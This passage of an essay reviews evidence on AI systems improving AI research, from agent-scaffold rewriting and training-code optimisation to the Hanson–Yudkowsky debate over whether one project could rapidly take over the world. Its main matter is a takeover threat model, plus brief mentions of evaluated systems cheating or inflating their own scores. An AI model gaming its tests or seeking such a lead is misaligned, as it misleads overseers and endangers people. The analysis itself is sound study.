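*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops built by Weco AI, which sells AI research agents. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, given a measurable goal and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The rewritten agent then works through a set of tasks in model training, algorithm design and scaffold design. AIDE² scores the agent's solutions on data the agent never saw, and keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the previous best.

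In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of about 0.011 per kept rewrite. Five of the seven came in the first half of the run.

The starting agent was a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco program. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about three fifths of the gain brought the starting agent up to the level people had already reached. The other two fifths is more impressive, because it means that eight days of computing improved on two years of human work, at least on these tasks.

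But seven successes are weak evidence that each one made the next possible. Suppose the grades of all 100 agents, including the first, were drawn at random from one unchanging distribution, so that no agent built on any other. On average, about four of the 99 later agents would still set a new record. The main run had more than that, but Weco's two repeat runs produced only two and four improvements, and the average of the three runs is 4.3. The comparison is rough, since many rewrites contained bugs and the starting agent wasn't a random draw.

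The tests on other tasks are stronger evidence that the gains were real. Srikanth and colleagues tried the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. The final agent, version 85, beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat Weco's production agent. But version 47 did better than version 85 on two of them, so the last two rewrites raised the grade without making the agent better at everything.

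Most of the changes dealt with familiar problems. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. Version 85 keeps five different strategies active and regularly tries the best solution under a new one. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes a typical prompt between 7 and 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for research.

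Other changes had less effect, or had effects that the grade wasn't meant to measure. Version 85 has a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When Weco replayed the rule on later runs, the rule had never changed a choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. This fixed a real fault, unlike Eurisko's rule that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries, but it could still have raised the agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

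### Does a better agent improve agents better?

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting but was not itself improved. It used Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash used by the agents it rewrote. This is more like a mechanic working on a series of cars than like Yudkowsky's seed AI, which would rewrite itself.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they called an ignition test. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared these with three runs under the production agent. The test comes close to Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, which is that a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work.

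The average grade ended at 0.780 under version 47 and at 0.782 under the production agent. It neared its final level after about 20 steps under version 47 and about 40 under the production agent, a difference that would be important if it held up. The runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

Both averages are also very close to 0.778, where the original run finished. This may mean that no agent can write a scaffold that gets much more out of Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. If so, the next large gain would have to come from a different model.

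The control experiment on the Darwin Gödel Machine gave a more favourable answer, but it compared improved agents with a very basic one. Weco's test set a higher standard by using a strong agent built by people as the comparison. Together, the results suggest that self-improvement helps a crude agent become competent at editing agents, but they leave open whether a competent one gains much more.

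### The first improvement is usually the largest

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave leading AI systems more freedom. Each system had 24 hours, four chips and $100 worth of help from another model to improve a small language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The system could change both the small model's weights and its scaffold. Xiao and colleagues scored the results on separate tasks in software repair, command-line work, app use, customer service and tool use with memory.

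GPT-6 Astra did best. With a small, nine-billion-parameter model, it raised the weighted average score from 1% to 31%, which was 83% of the way to a human-built reference system. Claude Opus 5 reached 24%, and three other systems scored 8% to 12%.

In runs that made progress, the first version the AI submitted for testing typically supplied about three quarters of the total gain. In 25 of the 28 such runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, no later step was as large. After the first version, new records were less than half as common in the second half of the remaining work as in the first half. Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of these later versions to estimate how often records would occur by chance, and found that only versions in the first half set records more often than that.

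The 100% ceiling on test scores doesn't explain why Astra's gains shrank. Its average of 31% was far below the ceiling, and in software repair it stopped at 24%. Something else must have held it back, such as the limits of the small model or of Astra's own research. But a ceiling can still affect any experiment that measures progress by the share of tasks solved. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if a score has a ceiling, an endless series of improvements must eventually shrink towards zero.

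Much of the first jump came from the weak starting point. The small model began with almost no scaffold and couldn't reliably produce commands in the required format, so fixing the format immediately brought a large gain. People working on the NanoGPT speedrun also made large early gains, mostly by catching up with published methods.

Of the 75 systems, 53 showed no sign of cheating, and Xiao and colleagues separated the effects of scaffold and training in those. The new scaffolds raised the average score by 15.7 points, and the new weights added 4.9. In the same scaffolds, the model maker's own instruction-trained weights scored 12 points higher on average than the weights the AI systems had trained. The AI systems were therefore much better at improving the code around the model than the model itself.

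Improvements to the scaffold could also undo improvements to the weights. In one run, Astra trained weights that solved five more tasks than the original model. It then revised the scaffold, and the same weights solved four fewer tasks than the original. After being retrained for the new scaffold, they solved four more. An AI that redesigns its own architecture would have the same problem on a larger scale, because what it had learned would fit the old design.

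Strong systems differed from weak ones mainly in judgement. Astra tried training in every software-repair and command-line run, but training lowered the score, so it submitted the original weights each time. Qwen3.8-max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also diagnosed faults and ran comparisons, but when training failed, it usually collected more data and trained again. Later improvements were hard to find even for Astra. In its longest run it tested 16 versions, and after a quick series of early gains, only two more versions beat the previous best score. Both required a change to the scaffold followed by retraining.

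### Training code and kernels

An AI can also work on the code that trains a model. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 records from the NanoGPT speedrun. Each agent was given the program behind one record and asked to reach the next. Some agents also received hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a research paper's. The best models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

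That result no longer reflects what AI can do. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described an experiment by Karpathy, whose program had started the speedrun. He let a coding agent work for two days on improving how a small language model was trained. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model by 11%.

In Karpathy's autoresearch system, an AI agent can edit only the training program, not the data or the test, according to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent runs about twelve short experiments an hour and keeps a change only if the score improves. Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, but the agent found things he had missed, such as the lack of a scaling factor in the part of the network that compares words.

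Training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and the average improvement made training about 0.6% faster. Only one experiment in 35 produced an improvement. A person might not have bothered with such a search, but failed experiments matter less when a machine can run them through the night. As Sunehag notes, each improvement can take more computation while taking less human effort.

This is very close to what Clark had in mind in 1998. People in the speedrun were making gains of about 1.4% every four days, while the agent found ten gains a day, though they were less than half as large. The two programs differ, and the speedrun's had been through far more competition, so the agent may have had easier gains to find. Schmid also warns that this was not a controlled study. The figures come from Karpathy, and two days are too short to show how soon the improvements would have run out.

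Anthropic reports much larger gains in a test of its own models. The company asks each new model to speed up the training code for a small language model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. More capable models find more improvements from the same starting point, which matches Hanson's first observation about smarter creatures. But each model starts from the same slow code, so the test doesn't measure how hard it would be to improve the previous model's version. A 52-fold gain also means that the original code was very inefficient, and the code Anthropic uses to train Claude probably isn't.

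Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved code that experts had already optimised for real use. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the basis for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, a basic calculation in neural networks. This made the kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) that does the calculation for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%. Such work had taken experts weeks, but AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments.

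AlphaEvolve's faster matrix kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces of code where a speed-up will have the most effect. Even so, the two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models and made Gemini 1% cheaper to train, which saves a lot of money. This creates a feedback loop, but a 1% saving has almost no effect on how quickly the next improvement arrives. Google Cloud also credits AlphaEvolve with a better way of scheduling work in data centres that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. If methods improve about threefold a year, matching a year of ordinary progress would take roughly 110 gains of 1%.

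### New network designs

Automated search for network designs is older than today's language models. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for another. Their system trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy and used the result to make better proposals. This approach, called neural architecture search, produced some very good image-recognition networks. But the results depended heavily on which building blocks people let the search combine. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that combining such blocks at random did about as well as leading search methods on two standard tests. People designed the transformer, the most valuable new network design of the period.

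ASI-Arch, presented in a 2025 paper, was supposed to remove this restriction. Language models proposed new designs, wrote the code, trained the networks and studied the results. The system worked on linear attention, a family of methods that take less computation than a transformer's usual way of comparing words. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of chip time, the paper reported 106 designs that beat the best earlier linear attention designs. It compared the result to the move with which AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol.

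The online post *ASI-ARCH* calls the paper's tone "pure hype" but judges the engineering less harshly. It expects some of the 106 designs to be duds and others to lead to something important. It also points out that ASI-Arch can't write a better version of itself. The networks it designs are not the language models that do the designing, so a better design doesn't make the next search more capable.

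The 106 designs are also mostly alternatives to one another, so a developer who adopts one usually gains nothing from the other 105. Because they were picked as the winners from 1,773 trials, luck may also have inflated their results, as it did the Polyglot score.

The small scale of the experiments is a more serious problem. They took an average of about eleven hours on a single chip, while a leading model needs millions of chip-hours. The comparison of transformers with older networks showed that a design's advantage on a small computer does little to predict its advantage on a large one. ASI-Arch may have found a design that would be much better at full scale, but its experiments were too small to reveal it. The makers of leading models have had good reason to try the published designs, and none has announced a gain comparable to the transformer's.

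### The results side by side

| System | What it could change | Search | Changes kept | Size of single gains | Total gain | Use elsewhere | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | 80 versions in about 2 weeks | Every working version, in an archive | Uneven, with two steps backwards | From 20% to 50% of SWE-bench tasks | Other models, tests and languages | Automatic tests |
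| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | 99 rewrites in 8 days | 7, five of them in the first half | 0.011 on average | Grade from 0.703 to 0.778 | Four other benchmarks | Hidden scores, run by Weco |
| GPT-6 Astra in CoEvoBench | A small model's weights and scaffold | 24 hours per run | One final version per run | The first was usually the largest | 83% of the gap to a human-built system | Separate tasks of the same kinds | Hidden tests and an audit |
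| Agents in the Speedrunning Benchmark | Training code | 19 known improvements | – | – | Struggled to reproduce them | – | Automatic timing |
| Autoresearch | Training code | About 700 experiments in 2 days | About 20 | 0.6% on average | 11% less training time | A larger model | Automatic score, reported by Karpathy |
| Claude in Anthropic's task | Training code for a small model | One task per model | – | – | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | – | Anthropic |
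| AlphaEvolve | A kernel used to train Gemini | Days | 1 | 23% for the kernel | 1% less training time | Google uses it | Automatic tests, run by Google |
| ASI-Arch | Network design | 1,773 experiments | 106 designs | – | Better than earlier linear-attention designs | – | Its makers |

AI systems have made the largest gains on tasks with a poor starting point, and the smallest on code that experts had already tuned. The systems' developers judged most of the results themselves. Automatic tests make it harder for them to fool themselves, but they still chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

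### Whole laboratories

An AI company's research includes much more than tasks that can be scored automatically. Chen and colleagues cite a report that by May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, but that choosing research problems still held the process back.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its September system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

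These two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% measures working time, and that Claude now does this part instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research would then take 74% as long as before, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the remaining work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is also consistent with this, because AI could account for most of the acceleration even if the acceleration is modest.

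Outside researchers have tested whether agents can manage a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' work and rejected it in both cases. A second test, of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. But this was one of the few trials judged by experts from outside the company that made the AI, and the agents had no score to optimize.

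### Why large gains can have a small effect

AlphaEvolve's kernel shows one reason in miniature. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general case with two processes that are both necessary and whose costs add up. If overall efficiency is A, and the efficiencies of the two processes are A₁ and A₂, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes cost the same at first and AI can improve only the second. Doubling A₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%, doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. Even a 52-fold gain in A₂ would leave overall efficiency at less than twice its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress is fast while the part that AI can improve still accounts for much of the cost, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part as well.

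Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its full capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Better training methods, by contrast, have improved efficiency by factors of hundreds or thousands and may improve it much further. So an AI that is very good at optimizing kernels could achieve nearly all the gains available there without changing the long-run rate of progress.

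AI systems also find most of their improvements where changes are easy to check. Autoresearch could test a change in about five minutes, and AlphaEvolve only had to time a kernel and confirm that its answers were right. A new architecture takes much longer to test. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal proof or an automatic test can check the results, and weakest where a model has to judge its own work. Almost all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study systems that improve against a fixed measure someone else chose. Deciding what is worth measuring is a separate task, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had to do more of it.

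Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help an AI find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, because algorithms are easy to test. Such an AI would keep getting better at making AI cheaper to train without becoming equally good at medicine or management. This would still count as recursive self-improvement, but not as the general rise in intelligence that Yudkowsky expected.

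None of these limits has to be permanent. AI could learn to improve the parts that now hold research back, and better models have already made the 2025 speedrunning results outdated. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that nobody knows at what point such obstacles will slow down research done by AI.

How much current systems can achieve also depends on where past progress came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If they are right, a system like autoresearch already does the kind of work that drives progress, and running many more copies of it could make a large difference. In Gundlach's experiments, however, most of the gain came from the transformer, and a search made up of five-minute experiments would probably have missed the transformer's advantage at large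 scale.

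## Whether one isolated project could outrun everyone else

Running more copies of a system like autoresearch would speed up research for anyone who could afford the chips. But Hanson's 1998 question was about an isolated seed AI, which has to improve faster than everyone else. In the local intelligence explosion he described in 2014, a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts with an AI that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat. Within weeks, the AI is powerful enough to take over the world.

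### Why a project would struggle to get away

The ordinary tools Hanson describes include all the other software on sale, which also keeps improving. He asked how a small project could become better at improving software than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can.

Hanson accepted that better software makes it easier to write still better software. But if this feedback works nearly as well outside a project as inside it, everyone speeds up and the project gains little on the others. The project could isolate itself to stop rivals from building on its discoveries, but then it couldn't sell them and would lose the revenue it needed to grow. Hanson compared such a project to a blacksmith forging a whole industry by himself.

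The one exception he allowed was copying a human brain into a computer. If engineers learned to do this, a project might gain a great deal at once, because a copy that almost works isn't much use. But this would move existing intelligence into machines rather than create more of it.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Hanson wrote that believers in a local explosion expect a powerful set of innovations in AI architecture that one team could find first and keep secret for long enough. He said they often assume research is vastly underfunded and a few geniuses produce most progress, and he rejected both assumptions. One reader complained that Hanson's sources often supported his claims less strongly than his wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

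A company can sell access to a model while keeping the training method secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and its researchers can still read what others publish. This weakens Hanson's point about revenue. But rivals can learn from a model on sale by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation, or by hiring people who worked on it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions both as ways companies behind the leaders might keep up.

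### Gains that rivals can't use

Hanson stated the case against his own view in his 2011 Overcoming Bias post about debating Yudkowsky. Suppose many powerful insights into thinking remain undiscovered, and people can't use them because that requires restructuring the mind. The first team to build such an insight into an AI might have a system that finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams share their results, and each discovery would widen the team's lead.

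Hanson replied that self-modifiable code is available to every AI team. A new learning rule that is useless to a human brain may still work in every laboratory's networks. But rivals can benefit only if they find out what the rule is and it also improves their own systems.

The experiments on scaffolds suggest that how well an improvement transfers to another system varies. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold helped another Claude model much more than it helped OpenAI's o3-mini, and the weights that GPT-6 Astra trained in CoEvoBench depended on the scaffold they were trained for. If an AI kept redesigning its parts to fit one another, rivals might have to copy the whole system to use its gains.

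In his account of human evolution, Hanson wrote that latecomers to farming and industry still benefited greatly. But humans kept nearly all the gains from their culture, because chimpanzees couldn't copy it or work alongside people well enough to benefit. This suggests that being first matters most when others can't copy the leader. The leading AI companies all train similar kinds of networks, so for now they are more like industrialising countries than like people and chimpanzees.

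### How a short lead could grow

A reader of Hanson's 2011 post argued that a project could gain a large advantage even if every insight were small. The first AI to surpass the best human at AI research might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week, and whoever had it first would benefit most.

Hanson argues that feedback doesn't favour the project if others have it too. He is right if everyone's ability doubles at a constant rate. But if the doublings get faster, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software would be, compared with that of a rival following exactly the same path either seven weeks or four months behind.

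| Time for software efficiency to double | With a seven-week lead | With a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 3 | 16 |
| 2 weeks | 11 | about 400 |

A project with a tenth of the world's AI chips would need software nine times as efficient as everyone else's to do as much work as all the others combined. With a seven-week lead, its efficiency would have to double about every two weeks. With a four-month lead, doubling every five or six weeks would be enough, which is within Forethought's rough guess of one to two months per doubling for automated research.

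The fast doublings must also last as long as the lead for the gap to reach the size in the table. If r is below 1 and computing power is fixed, the doublings slow down and the leader's advantage shrinks.

The table probably favours the leader, because it assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. Real rivals do learn, and their AI systems would help them copy faster. A lead of seven weeks today could shrink to one week if copying sped up as much as research did. A small lead can become decisive without any extraordinary discovery, but only if progress keeps accelerating and copying doesn't speed up as much.

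### Thousands of researchers in one project

Unlike the blacksmith, an AI company can run thousands of AI agents as researchers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026.

These agents still depend on people. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it can mostly complete it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company. Thirty thousand agents may therefore contribute much less than 30,000 independent researchers would.

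Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots. Yudkowsky's imagined physicists, who all had the same ability, would have got stuck at the same point. A company can reduce this problem by using several models and giving its agents different instructions. Outside users are harder to replace, because they try a product in situations its makers never considered. In 2011 Hanson gave the variety of users and builders as a reason to expect innovation to come from many places.

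A large community of agents makes a project much less like the blacksmith, but it doesn't put the project ahead of rivals with similar communities. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic as one of several companies working on recursive self-improvement, and reports that OpenAI is also trying to automate research. Anthropic also sells some of the same tools to others. By mid-2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, was making 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub.

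### How fast gains have spread

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero showed that one laboratory could pull far ahead of everyone else with a simple design. But few companies were competing to build Go programs, which made it easier to get far ahead. Language models are a better test because many well-funded companies compete to build them.

GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

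These figures exaggerate how often one company overtook another. On a slightly later list from Epoch AI, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, and the lead passed between companies only nine times. From February 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI was ahead about 80% of the time, including three periods of roughly six to seven months. Some of the margins were also tiny. Claude 3 Opus, for example, beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes of lead.

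Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the most informative case because one company had a large gain first. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1 in December, it was 7.5 points ahead of any other company's best model, or about half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

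In January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than either of them and which anyone could download. Google overtook o1 by the end of March, though OpenAI regained the lead about two weeks later. A method associated with much faster progress had spread to rivals within months, as Hanson would expect, but OpenAI still led for most of the following year.

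Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, show how long it takes for an ability to become widely available. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best of them were an average of four months behind the leading closed models. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than the best open one. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score increased the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of about three months.

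Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest, because their developers may concentrate more on improving their scores on those tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. It also found that Chinese models, many of which are open, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

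All of these gaps are much shorter than Bostrom expected. He thought the delays between projects would resemble those between countries building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. But Epoch measured the gaps in AI while people were still doing much of the research. If software efficiency began to double every few weeks, a lead of a few months could matter as much as a lead of several years does now.

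### Models that the public doesn't see

A ranking of released models can't show how far ahead a company's internal models are. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

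Release dates accurately reflect the gaps between companies only if every company waits equally long before releasing a model. If one company waits five months to release a model and its rival waits one month to release an equally capable one, both models could appear on the same day even though the first company was four months ahead.

Epoch's list of leading models doesn't include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so it may miss a large advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from Anthropic's own scores that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months, but these scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic later took the lead on Epoch's list, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by less than one point. The public scores can't show whether the earlier jump was smaller than it looked or rivals had caught up.

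Even a complete ranking wouldn't show how much each model speeds up the work on its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. If one company's figures rose much faster than its rivals', this could be an early sign that it was pulling away. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its own staff's, which would make its claims easier to check. But evaluators would need comparable information from several companies to detect a growing lead.

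### If everyone speeds up together

AI progress could speed up greatly without one project leaving the others behind. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and technology, expected such a speedup once AI worked well enough for people to notice. AI would then attract investment and talent, which would bring faster results and still more investment. He compared this to aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in Paris.

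Clark's argument that small gains are enough if they come fast doesn't require an isolated project. AI could still surpass human ability quickly if a dozen companies found the gains and copied them from one another. An industry could also make a series of large gains, with each company building on the last one's breakthrough. Yudkowsky needs an isolated project for his stronger conclusion that a single AI would overtake the rest of the world.

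Hanson argued that progress is both slow and shared. If the whole industry accelerated, he would be wrong about the speed, at least within AI, but his claim that no single project would outrun the rest would stand. His own extrapolation from economic history even allowed for a world economy that doubles every few weeks. Refuting his claim about a single project would require evidence that its lead would keep growing even while its rivals used AI to speed up their own research.
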